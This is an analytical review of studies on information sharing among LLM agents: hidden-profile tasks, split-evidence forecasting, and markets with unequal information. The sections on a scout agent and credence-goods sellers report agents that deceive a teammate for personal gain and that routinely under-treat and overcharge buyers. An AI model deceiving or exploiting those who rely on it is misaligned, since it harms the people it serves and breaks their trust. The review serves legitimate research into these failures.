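GPT-4.1 did better than people with all the facts and worse when it had to get them from others.

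These results show how badly a team can do when the shared facts mislead it, but not how often that happens, because the selection rule kept only tasks on which the agents start out wrong and need each other's facts. In ordinary work, the shared facts will often support the right answer, and a team can then ignore its private facts without harm.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, found much smaller losses on medical and disaster-response questions, which may need only some of the available facts. In two comparisons with a system that had all the information, spreading reliable information among several agents lowered the accuracy of their answers by 6.9% and 12.4%, but lowered their score for reconstructing the whole situation by about 34% in both. A team can therefore answer the current question correctly while missing facts that it will need for the next one.

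### Longer discussions, other instructions and larger groups

Li, Naito and Shirado then varied the discussions, using GPT-4.1 and three tasks:

| Version | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| Standard, 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Agents know that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Instructions to share all information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
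| An extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |
| Every agent must state all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

The researchers suggest that agents did worse after 20 rounds than after 15 because longer discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. The standard errors of these figures are about 3 and 7 points, so the drop could also be due to chance. Telling the agents to cooperate or to reason step by step made little difference.

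A single dissenter raised accuracy a great deal, probably by delaying agreement until agents had shared more facts. With three dissenters, accuracy fell back to 24.2%. Telling agents to share everything doubled the accuracy but left more than half of the answers wrong. The limit of one or two sentences may have kept agents from sharing enough, since a leader in the evacuation task has eight facts and can't tell which one is private.

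GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 51.4% in groups of three to 32.1% in groups of four and 2.3% in groups of seven. This does not show that adding agents to a given task makes it harder, because the groups of seven had only five tasks, which were different from the smaller groups' tasks. Larger groups also had more facts to bring out, since the instructions for writing tasks require every private fact to be necessary. If each fact independently had an 80% chance of coming up, three would all come up 51% of the time and seven only 21% of the time.

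### Failure to share or failure to combine?

Li, Naito and Shirado conclude that agents can combine facts once they have them, but don't consider what others might know and haven't said. In their reading of the transcripts, the weaker models settled quickly on an option that the shared facts favoured, while Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out when a fact was new to it and asked for more information.

The main comparison, between groups and single agents, cannot establish this by itself. A single agent reads all the facts in one list and answers once, while a group member has to pick them out of a conversation in which the others may already favour a wrong option. The group member could fail because nobody mentioned a fact or because it ignored one that somebody did.

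Forced disclosure is much better evidence, since it raised accuracy from 23.3% to 96.7%. But single agents with all the facts got only 73.3% on these tasks, so forced disclosure did more than make up for the scattered information. Discussion may have corrected individual mistakes, or hearing the facts from several agents may have drawn attention to those facts. A fairer benchmark would be a group whose members all start with every fact and then discuss them.

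The 46.7% for agents told to share everything is ambiguous too. The agents may have left facts out, or they may have overlooked facts that others shared. Counting the private facts that came up in each discussion would help show which happened.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* separates the possible failures by controlling what the messages contain. In one task, one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type the company delivered. With two equally common types, each agent will put the chance of a match at 50% whatever it has seen, so exchanging probabilities doesn't help, just as it didn't help the two people with dice. In a fuller version of the task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 test cases, while forwarding the specifications gave the right answer in all of them. The evacuation task has the same structure,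 so the leaders need to share facts and not only opinions.

In another task, one agent knows an error code and another has a manual with up to 64 entries. Their messages can total only 64 tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read. The team got 74 of 100 cases right when the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the first agent could ask about its code.

Agents can also fail to use information even when they receive all of it. The final agent received the whole of a compressed manual of 1,024 entries but got only 22 of 25 cases right. It got all 25 right when it had more room to reason.

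iAgents, a system from 2024, was an early attempt to make agents ask. Each agent keeps a plan of what it still needs to find out and uses it to guide the conversation. This suits the agent with the error code, which knows what it is missing. It is less help to a village leader who has no idea that there is a dam.

### When the messages themselves are the problem

A team can also do badly when every member has all the information. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three agents, called directors, told a fourth, the builder, how to build a structure of toy blocks. Each director saw one side of the target. The builder could place or remove one block per turn and had 20 turns. Some structures started partly built, so the researchers measured progress by how much the share of correctly placed blocks rose.

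With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, they found:

| Set-up | Rise in correct blocks (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One builder sees all three sides, no directors | 62.4 |
| Directors and builder all see all three sides | 10.1 |
| Each director sees only one side | 5.8 |

Most of the progress disappeared before the researchers hid anything. Part of that drop may be because the lone builder also had a tool that offered three legal moves per turn based on the real target. The further drop from 10.1 to 5.8 is smaller than the reported uncertainty of the 10.1 figure (±4.6), so the experiment doesn't show how much separating the views reduced progress.

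The directors' messages were often hard to use. The builder's moves succeeded less often when a director got a block's colour, size or layer wrong. Some directors kept giving instructions about a side that was already complete, and following those instructions was associated with more failed moves. In the teams with separate views, progress rose by 5.8 points when the builder had a tool that estimated how much each instruction would advance the structure, and by 1.4 points without it. Prompting the builder to consider whether each message was accurate, relevant and clear increased the 5.8-point gain to 8.7 points, a borderline result (p ≈ 0.05). With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, the same prompt made almost no difference.

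### Dividing the evidence on purpose

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams can benefit from unequal information. If all the agents read the same documents, they tend to make the same mistakes, and discussion can't add much. Its system, InfoDelphi, therefore gives its three agents partly different evidence.

They tested it on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Each question came with up to 30 documents collected in advance. All three agents saw the half that a search program ranked as most relevant. The system divided the rest among them, giving each document to only one agent. With 30 documents, each agent read the 15 shared documents and five that the others didn't see.

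Each agent first gives a probability and its reasons, then reads those of the other agents and gives a new forecast. The system averages the log odds of the final forecasts, with more weight on forecasts far from 50%. The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.

| System, using GPT-5.4-mini | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no documents | 0.201 | 66.7% |
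| One agent, all documents | 0.216 | 69.9% |
| Ordinary debate, all documents | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| InfoDelphi, all documents public | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| InfoDelphi, half public, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| InfoDelphi, half public, agents exchange forecasts but not reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| InfoDelphi, half public, full discussion | 0.178 | 77.9% |

InfoDelphi's Brier score is 12% better than ordinary debate's and 18% better than a single agent's with all the documents. But these systems differ in more than how the documents are distributed. The best test of splitting the documents among agents compares InfoDelphi with a version in which all documents are public. Splitting them improves the Brier score by 0.015 and accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, or about eight questions out of 375.

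That gain could easily be noise. The researchers ran the full system three times on GPT-5.4-mini, and its Brier score averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The 0.178 is better than that average, and the all-public version's 0.193 is within one standard deviation of it. The significance tests compare InfoDelphi with other systems, such as ordinary debate (p = 0.021), but not with the all-public version.

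The case for exchanging reasons is stronger, because the Brier score worsens by 0.033 without them. Agents that exchanged only probabilities did no better than agents that didn't communicate, as one would expect if the reasons contain the private evidence.

Li, Tao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for splitting the evidence. They treat an agent's error as a weighted sum of an error from public documents, with weight ρ, and an independent error from private ones, with weight 1 − ρ. Here ρ is the share of documents that are public. If the two errors are equally large, the correlation between any two agents' errors is:

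ρ²/(ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

This correlation is 1 when everything is public and 0.5 when half is. By the earlier formula for the effective number of agents, three agents would be worth 1.5 independent ones when half is public, instead of one when everything is. However, the variance of each agent's error in this model is proportional to ρ² + (1 − ρ)², which also falls by half. The model thus assumes that taking documents away makes each agent more accurate, which would need evidence.

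Splitting documents among agents can help only if LLMs handle long collections of documents badly, because an agent that used all its evidence perfectly could not gain by losing some of it. In one example from the paper, the question was whether buyers would commit over $1.8 billion to a sale of digital tokens. A single agent with all the documents gave a 95% probability, swayed by reports of huge demand. In InfoDelphi, the agents began at 86%, 12% and 3%. Two of them had noticed the actual total, $1.39 billion, and after reading their reasons, the agent at 86% dropped to 11%. The final forecast was 6%, and the answer was no.

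The example is flawed because one agent also cited a Polymarket page showing that the question had already resolved to "no". The researchers meant to include only documents from before the outcome. If other questions' documents included such pages too, a split might help mainly by making the leaked answer stand out to one agent.

Splitting documents among agents doesn't help if the documents all support the same conclusion. On a question about whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, all three agents started at 98% because they had read about strikes in June. Discussion raised the forecast to 99.6%, but the answer was again no.

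### Why the results can both hold

HiddenBench's shared facts are designed to point to a wrong answer, while InfoDelphi gives every agent the most relevant documents, so an InfoDelphi agent that ignores the others still has a fair chance of being right. Losing one private document also matters less in InfoDelphi because several documents may report the same thing, whereas one missing fact in HiddenBench can make the answer impossible to find.

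The discussion rules also differ. InfoDelphi requires each agent to write down its forecast, its reasons and the documents it used before it sees anyone else's view. HiddenBench agents speak in turn, in one or two sentences, so an early speaker can sway the others before they have mentioned their own facts. InfoDelphi's prompts don't tell agents that their evidence differs either. InfoDelphi seems to get agents to share private evidence by asking for their reasons, without relying on them to realise that others lack it.

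The single agents used as the benchmark also face different problems. In HiddenBench, they read a short list of facts, and most models get over 80% right. In the forecasting test, they read up to 30 noisy documents and get worse Brier scores than an agent that reads none, so a team has much more room to improve on them.

In both sets of results, agents did well when they shared what they knew. HiddenBench groups that had to state all their facts beat single agents with the same facts, and InfoDelphi's agents did best when they exchanged reasons. A designer could therefore divide the reading among agents to make it manageable, provided they then pass on what they find. Giving HiddenBench's agents InfoDelphi's rules would test how much of the failure comes from the discussion format.

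### When seeing more of one's peers does harm

Agents can also learn about one another's behaviour, and this is not always good for the group. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten identical agents play six games for 20 rounds. Each agent knew its own history and usually a summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added up to 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. With 90 links, everyone could see everyone. The agents couldn't send messages, and most of the games gave each agent its own payoff. The table gives the group's total welfare, with later rounds counting slightly less:

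| Game | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether an unknown option pays well | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Choosing numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Hunting a stag, which succeeds only if all ten join | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Contributing to a project that pays only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Going to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't crowded | 192 | 125 |

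The shared pool shows how more information can hurt. Each agent has 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed to the pool becomes five, split among the ten agents, so the contributor gets back half a token while the group gains four. The payoff rules imply that a welfare of 9,299 corresponds to an average contribution of about 13 tokens, and 5,514 to about 6. Agents that could see their peers tended to copy low contributions. In the bar game, agents tended to do the opposite of what they had seen, which can leave the bar crowded one night and empty the next.

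Welfare didn't change steadily as the researchers added links, and the trend for the stag hunt was not statistically significant. All the agents ran on one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and other models might copy generosity instead. The harm appeared only where an agent's own interest conflicted with the group's or where the group needed its members to act differently from one another. In the number game, where the agents share a single goal, seeing more of each other's choices helped. The links carried no private evidence about the world, so the results are no reason for a team with a common goal to hide facts from its members.

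When interests conflicted or crowding was a problem, outcomes also depended on who could see whom. Ilami and Heydari compared four networks with 40 links each. In the three games where more links led to worse outcomes, the worst network had two tightly connected groups with a single bridge between them, and its welfare was 13% to 33% lower than the best network's. Ilami and Heydari think bad habits became entrenched inside each group, but the networks differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

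## Evidence: do better-informed agents exploit the others, and which rules stop them?

The teammates in HiddenBench had nothing to gain by withholding facts. Huang and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the better-informed agent could benefit from doing so, one with two scouts on the same team and the other with a supplier and a purchaser.

### A scout that misreports the map

The scouts are two agents that play drones exploring a grid. Each cell has a hidden value of −1, 0, 1 or 2. In every round, a coordinator picks four cells and sends them to Agent 1, which knows the whole map. Agent 1 tells Agent 2 what the cells are worth, and Agent 2 has no other way to find out. Agent 2 then chooses a cell, and Agent 1 chooses from those that remain.

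Agent 1 made 128 reports over eight games of four rounds each, and 72 (56%) were false. The number of false reports per game ranged from 6 to 12 out of 16.

The instructions gave Agent 1 a reason to lie. Both agents were to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Suppose the four cells are worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. The team's best total is 3, whichever agent takes the 2. If Agent 1 reports honestly, Agent 2 will take the 2 and Agent 1 will get the 1. If Agent 1 swaps those two values in its report, Agent 2 will take the 1 and Agent 1 will get the 2. The lie gains Agent 1 a point without lowering the team's total. The most common false reports were of this kind, with a 2 reported as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

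In one game that Huang and colleagues print in two tables, eight or nine of the 16 reports were false. The count is uncertain because the tables disagree about one report. It is based on the values in the tables because some of the deception marks in one table contradict the values beside them. Agent 1 took the 2 and Agent 2 took the 1 in every round, so Agent 1 finished with 8 points and Agent 2 with 4. The team's total of 12 was the highest possible, so the game doesn't count as exploitation under the definition the researchers use elsewhere, which requires the group to end up worse off.

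The 56% figure also depends on how Agent 1 lied. Swapping two values in every round makes half of the reports false. Agent 1 could have got the same cells by reporting only the 2 as worthless, which would have made only a quarter of the reports false.

All eight games used the same instructions, so the experiment can't show whether Agent 1 would have lied without a score of its own. A designer could remove the motive by dividing the team's score equally or by letting Agent 1 choose first. Huang and colleagues recommend audits and reporting rules that make honesty the better strategy, because warnings in the prompt were often not enough in their other experiments. They did not test any of these remedies on the scouts.

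### A supplier that knows the purchaser's limit

The bargaining experiment is the negotiation described earlier, in which a supplier can produce a good for 40 and a purchaser would pay up to 120. A second version uses 70 and 150, so a deal creates a gain of 80 in both versions. The two sides have ten rounds to agree on a price. The supplier's surplus share is the part of the gain it receives.

Huang and colleagues gave the supplier four levels of information. At the first, it knew only its own cost. At the second, it had a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry. At the third, it knew for certain that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier. At the fourth, it also knew the purchaser's limit.

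The supplier's share was largest at the highest level, at 0.56 in the first version and 0.68 in the second. These shares correspond to the following prices:

40 + 0.56 × 80 = 84.8

70 + 0.68 × 80 = 124.4

An even split would have given prices of 80 and 110. A supplier that knew it could charge almost 120 settled for about 85, which is much milder than "exploitation" suggests. LLM agents may be inclined to split gains evenly. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* summarizes Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) as finding that fair splits were common when people sent LLM agents to negotiate for them.

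Less complete information had no consistent effect. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first version and raised it in the second. In the second version, agreement fell to near zero when the supplier knew that the purchaser had no alternative but didn't know the purchaser's limit. Huang and colleagues describe suppliers with this information as opening with a very high price and conceding little, while purchasers bluffed about having other options. If neither gives way, both lose their share of the 80, so the supplier's advantage would hurt the supplier too.

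However, the researchers ran only three negotiations in each group. If every negotiation had a 50% chance of failing, there would be about a 66% chance that all three failed in at least one of the eight groups. The researchers also warn that they cannot match the group numbers in their record of agreements to the information levels, so readers can't check which groups failed. The surplus share covers only completed deals, so it leaves out the losses from failed ones.

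The groups may also have differed in more than the supplier's information. The paper's appendix describes a purchaser with a tight deadline at one level and a purchaser that knows it has no other supplier at the next, so the purchasers' instructions may have changed too.

### A relief centre with an old record

The same appendix gives an example that combines unequal information with an outdated central belief. A relief centre can send an airdrop to one of two refugee camps. Its records show that Camp A has more food than Camp B. Camp A then reports that a flood has destroyed its main granary and that its remaining food will be inedible within 12 hours. Camp B reports that a quarantine will stop all land transport in 24 hours.

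The centre chose Camp B, partly because Camp A "still has more food reserves". It repeated this belief alongside the report of the flood that had made the belief outdated. It also assumed that Camp B would soon be unable to receive any supplies, but a ban on land transport doesn't prevent a later airdrop. Only an airdrop to Camp A had a deadline.

This is a single run, and Huang and colleagues don't compare it with one in which the centre had no record of the camps' reserves. It shows how an old belief can persist despite contrary evidence, but not whether the belief determined the outcome.

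### A market in which only the seller knows what the buyer needs

A car that rattles may need a new bolt or a new suspension, and the driver has to rely on the garage to say which. Such repairs are credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* studies a market for credence goods in which GPT-5.1 agents act as both buyers and sellers.

The market has four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Buyers gain 10 if the seller solves the problem and nothing otherwise, and they pay either way. The big treatment costs the seller 6 and solves both kinds of problem. The small treatment costs 2 and solves only small ones.

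Each seller first posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. Each buyer then chooses a seller or stays out of the market and receives 1.6. A buyer who enters must accept whatever treatment the seller chooses. The seller learns what the problem is at no cost and can cheat in three ways:

- *Under-treatment* is giving the small treatment for a big problem, which leaves the problem unsolved.
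- *Over-treatment* is giving the big treatment for a small problem, which wastes 4.
- *Overcharging* is giving the small treatment and billing for the big one, which transfers money from buyer to seller without wasting any.

If every seller were honest, the average treatment would cost 4 and create a gain of 6. With four buyers, total income would be 24 per round.

With no rules, a selfish seller always earns the most by giving the small treatment and charging the big price, p. The treatment works half the time, so a buyer who foresees this expects to earn 5 − p. Staying out pays 1.6, so buyers enter only if p is 3 or less. Sellers compete down to 3 and make a profit of 1 per buyer, while buyers get 2 each. The total is 4 × (1 + 2), or 12. Half the possible income is lost because big problems go unsolved.

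*Verifiability* means that the buyer can see which treatment it received, so the seller can't overcharge. The seller still chooses the treatment, and will prefer the more profitable one. Prices of 3 and 7 give a profit of 1 on either treatment, so the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one. Buyers who understand this will look for sellers with equal profit margins. Each buyer then pays 5 on average for a solved problem and is left with 5, each seller earns 1, and the total payoff is 24.

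Under *liability*, the seller must solve the problem but can still overcharge, so buyers expect to pay the big price every time. Competition brings that price down to 5, sellers make an average profit of 1, and the total is again 24.

These predictions require both sides to think about incentives, and verifiability also requires that sellers who gain nothing by cheating will be honest.

### One meeting

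The researchers gave all the sellers in a market one of four sets of instructions. Default sellers received only the description of the game. The researchers told the others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two sides' total payoff. They ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of instructions and rule.

The table gives the average prices for the small and big treatments and the share of buyers that entered:

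| Sellers' objective | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 and 8, none | 4 and 7, all | 8 and 8, all |
| Own payoff | 5 and 7, none | 5 and 9, none | 8 and 8, all |
| Fairness | 4 and 8, none | 6 and 8, none | 6 and 8, all |
| Total payoff | 2 and 6, nearly all | 2 and 3, all | 2 and 6, all |

Without rules, the market collapsed unless sellers charged very little. Default and self-interested sellers set prices well above 3 and always planned to under-treat and overcharge, so buyers were right to stay away. But buyers couldn't tell fair sellers from selfish ones, so they also avoided the fair sellers, who were mostly honest, and both sides lost a worthwhile trade. At prices of 4 and 8, an honest seller would have left buyers with an average of 4, well above the 1.6 they got by staying out.

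Verifiability failed for a different reason. Default sellers earned 2 on the small treatment and 1 on the big one, so they had a motive to under-treat. Buyers who recognized this would have expected only 5 − 4 = 1 and stayed out, yet all of them entered. The self-interested sellers set equal margins, as the theory recommends, but buyers avoided them. This was the right choice, because these sellers planned to cheat even though it earned them nothing extra. Buyers seem to have responded to low prices and overlooked the incentives those prices gave sellers.

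Liability brought every buyer into the market, whatever the sellers' objective, because it didn't depend on anyone understanding incentives. But default and self-interested sellers kept most of the benefit. At their price of 8, a buyer gets 2 and the seller makes an average of 4, while the theory predicted 5 for the buyer and 1 for the seller. Outside a simulation, somebody also has to prove that the seller failed to solve the problem, which the researchers point out is often impossible.

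### Sixteen rounds

The researchers then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination, leaving out liability because it had already solved the problem. They also tested reputation by keeping sellers' labels fixed in half of the markets, so that a buyer could remember how each seller had treated it, and changing the labels every round in the other half. Buyers never learned about one another's experiences.

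In theory, this kind of reputation shouldn't matter. A selfish seller will cheat in the last round because it has no future business to protect. Buyers know this, so the seller gains nothing by being honest in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1.

Repetition brought buyers into the market. With self-interested sellers and no rules, almost nobody bought at first, but prices fell and most buyers were buying by the fourth round. The sellers continued to cheat them. The next table shows how often a buyer with a big problem got the small treatment. The figures for people, which the researchers used for comparison, come from an experiment with the same market by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011).

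| Rules | Default sellers | Self-interested sellers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Reputation | 87% | 100% | 64% |
| Verifiability | 100% | 97% | 53% |
| Both | 99% | 100% | 36% |

Human sellers often cheated, but the rules restrained them, and the two rules together halved under-treatment. Among GPT-5.1 sellers, only reputation with the default objective made a noticeable difference, and even then the benefit was partial. Overcharging among actual customers rose from 62% to 100%, although the sellers planned slightly less of it across all potential customers.

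The buyers did little to punish fraud. They usually chose the cheapest seller, so without rules, a seller with any customers had about three of the four buyers, compared with one or two in the human markets. A seller could therefore cheat customers and then win them back with a low price.

The prompts may have influenced the sellers' behaviour. All sellers without liability were told that they were not legally obliged to solve the buyer's problem, and all were told to find a strategy and stay in character. Even the default sellers therefore had a hint that they could leave a problem unsolved. The instructions also referred to everyone only as "Player A" or "Player B", and a model might treat customers differently in what looks like real work. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

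### Did reputation and verifiability lower incomes?

The reported incomes suggest that reputation can do harm. With self-interested sellers, it lowered the market's total income from 15.2 to 9.8 per round. The buyers bore the loss, ending with about 0.9 each, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out. With default sellers, reputation raised the total from 14.6 to 20.2. Both changes were highly significant. Verifiability lowered the reported income in three of four comparisons, although the theory predicts that income would double.

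But some of these incomes are too high for the behaviour that supposedly produced them. If half of all problems are big and sellers always under-treat, four buyers can create an income of at most 12. The self-interested sellers always under-treated and had a reported income of 15.2. That requires about 69% of the buyers they treated to have had small problems, compared with about 47% in the markets with reputation. Buyers don't know their problem when they choose a seller, so their choices can't explain the difference.

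One can correct for this by taking the paper's figures for how many buyers entered and how often sellers under-treated them, and assuming that exactly half of the problems were big:

| Rules | Default, reported | Default, corrected | Self-interested, reported | Self-interested, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 10.7 | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| Reputation | 20.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Verifiability | 8.0 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 11.7 |
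| Both | 15.2 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 12.0 |

After the correction, reputation slightly raises income in a market with self-interested sellers rather than hurting the market, because 78% of buyers enter instead of 67%. It still helps with default sellers, but by 2.0 instead of 5.6. Verifiability now raises income in three of the four comparisons and lowers it slightly in the other. The reported harm may therefore come from the mix of problems the buyers happened to have.

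All the corrected incomes are between 10 and 13, about half of the possible 24. Neither rule could raise them much further while sellers kept under-treating almost everyone with a big problem.

The comparison with people needs a similar correction. The researchers measure efficiency as the share of the possible gain that a market achieves beyond what its members would get without trading. In the human experiment, both buyers and sellers received 1.6 if they didn't trade, so the starting point was 8 × 1.6 = 12.8. In the GPT-5.1 markets, only buyers did, so it was 4 × 1.6 = 6.4. Without rules, people earned a total of 14.3 and default agents 14.6, yet the efficiency figures are 13% and 47%. The claim that agents' markets are generally more efficient than people's rests partly on this difference in starting points.

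### Telling the sellers to be fair

Changing the sellers' objective had a much larger effect than either rule. Without verifiability, fair sellers under-treated only 2% to 5% of buyers with big problems, and sellers with the total-payoff objective under-treated 3% to 6%. Income exceeded 21 in all of these markets, and correcting for the mix of problems changes it by less than 1.

Both objectives had drawbacks. Without verifiability, fair sellers gave about a quarter of the buyers with small problems the expensive treatment, perhaps because this brought buyers' and sellers' payoffs closer together. Sellers maximising the total payoff charged so little that each lost about 1 per round. Attracting customers at a loss can raise the total payoff, but no business could afford to do it for long.

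A company that runs both sides of a market could give its sellers a fair objective, but when separate firms own the agents, each seller's owner has to want one. Verifiability may help, because under that rule fair sellers earned 0.85 per round without reputation and 1.15 with it, while self-interested sellers earned 0.54 and 0.85. An owner interested only in profit might prefer a fair agent. However, fair sellers competed only with one another in these markets, so the results don't show how one would do against three self-interested sellers that undercut its prices.

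Buyers would also need to know the seller's objective. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* summarises an earlier experiment with human buyers, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, in which sellers who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by delegating their decisions to an LLM whose objective buyers could see. When buyers could not see the objective, they trusted LLM sellers less than human ones. In the one-round markets without liability, every buyer avoided the fair sellers. Those sellers might have attracted buyers by publishing their objective, provided that buyers could trust the published version.

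### What disclosure did for human buyers

Another rule is to publish information about quality. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 330 people, so it is evidence about human buyers of AI, not about AI agents.

Each person made 30 judgements, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin image showed signs of cancer, and earned money for correct answers. They could make each judgement themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

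Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well on tests despite poor training data. A low score therefore always meant a bad system, while a high score was less conclusive. From these figures, we can calculate how often a system would be right:

| Bad systems out of ten | Chosen at random | Chosen from those with a high score |
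|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

The score matters most when six of the ten systems are bad. In that case, someone who is right 55% of the time should delegate if they can see the scores and decide alone if they can't. When nine are bad, even a high-scoring system is a poor choice, because three of the four high-scoring systems are bad.

Without scores, people delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slowly from feedback. To delegate well, they would have needed a good estimate of how common bad systems were, which the researchers didn't give them. A central source could provide this kind of base rate.

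Scores helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they delegated. According to Erlei and colleagues, the benefit was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. In the table, a high-scoring system from a pool with six bad ones is right almost as often as a random one from a pool with three, which may explain this. When nine systems were bad, people gained less from the scores and were worse at using them.

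Another 30 people chose from the pool with nine bad systems but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system. They avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of their judgements, and earned about 20% less than if they had always used the good one. The researchers suggest that risk aversion may be one reason. An AI buyer might follow the information more consistently, but the GPT-5.1 buyers also had useful information, in the sellers' prices, and mostly failed to work out what it implied.

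Nobody manipulated the scores in this experiment, and the simulated systems couldn't change in response to them. A real seller could train its system to do well on whatever test produces the score, which would increase the share of bad systems with high scores. If that share rose from a third to all of them, the scores would no longer help buyers tell good systems from bad ones.
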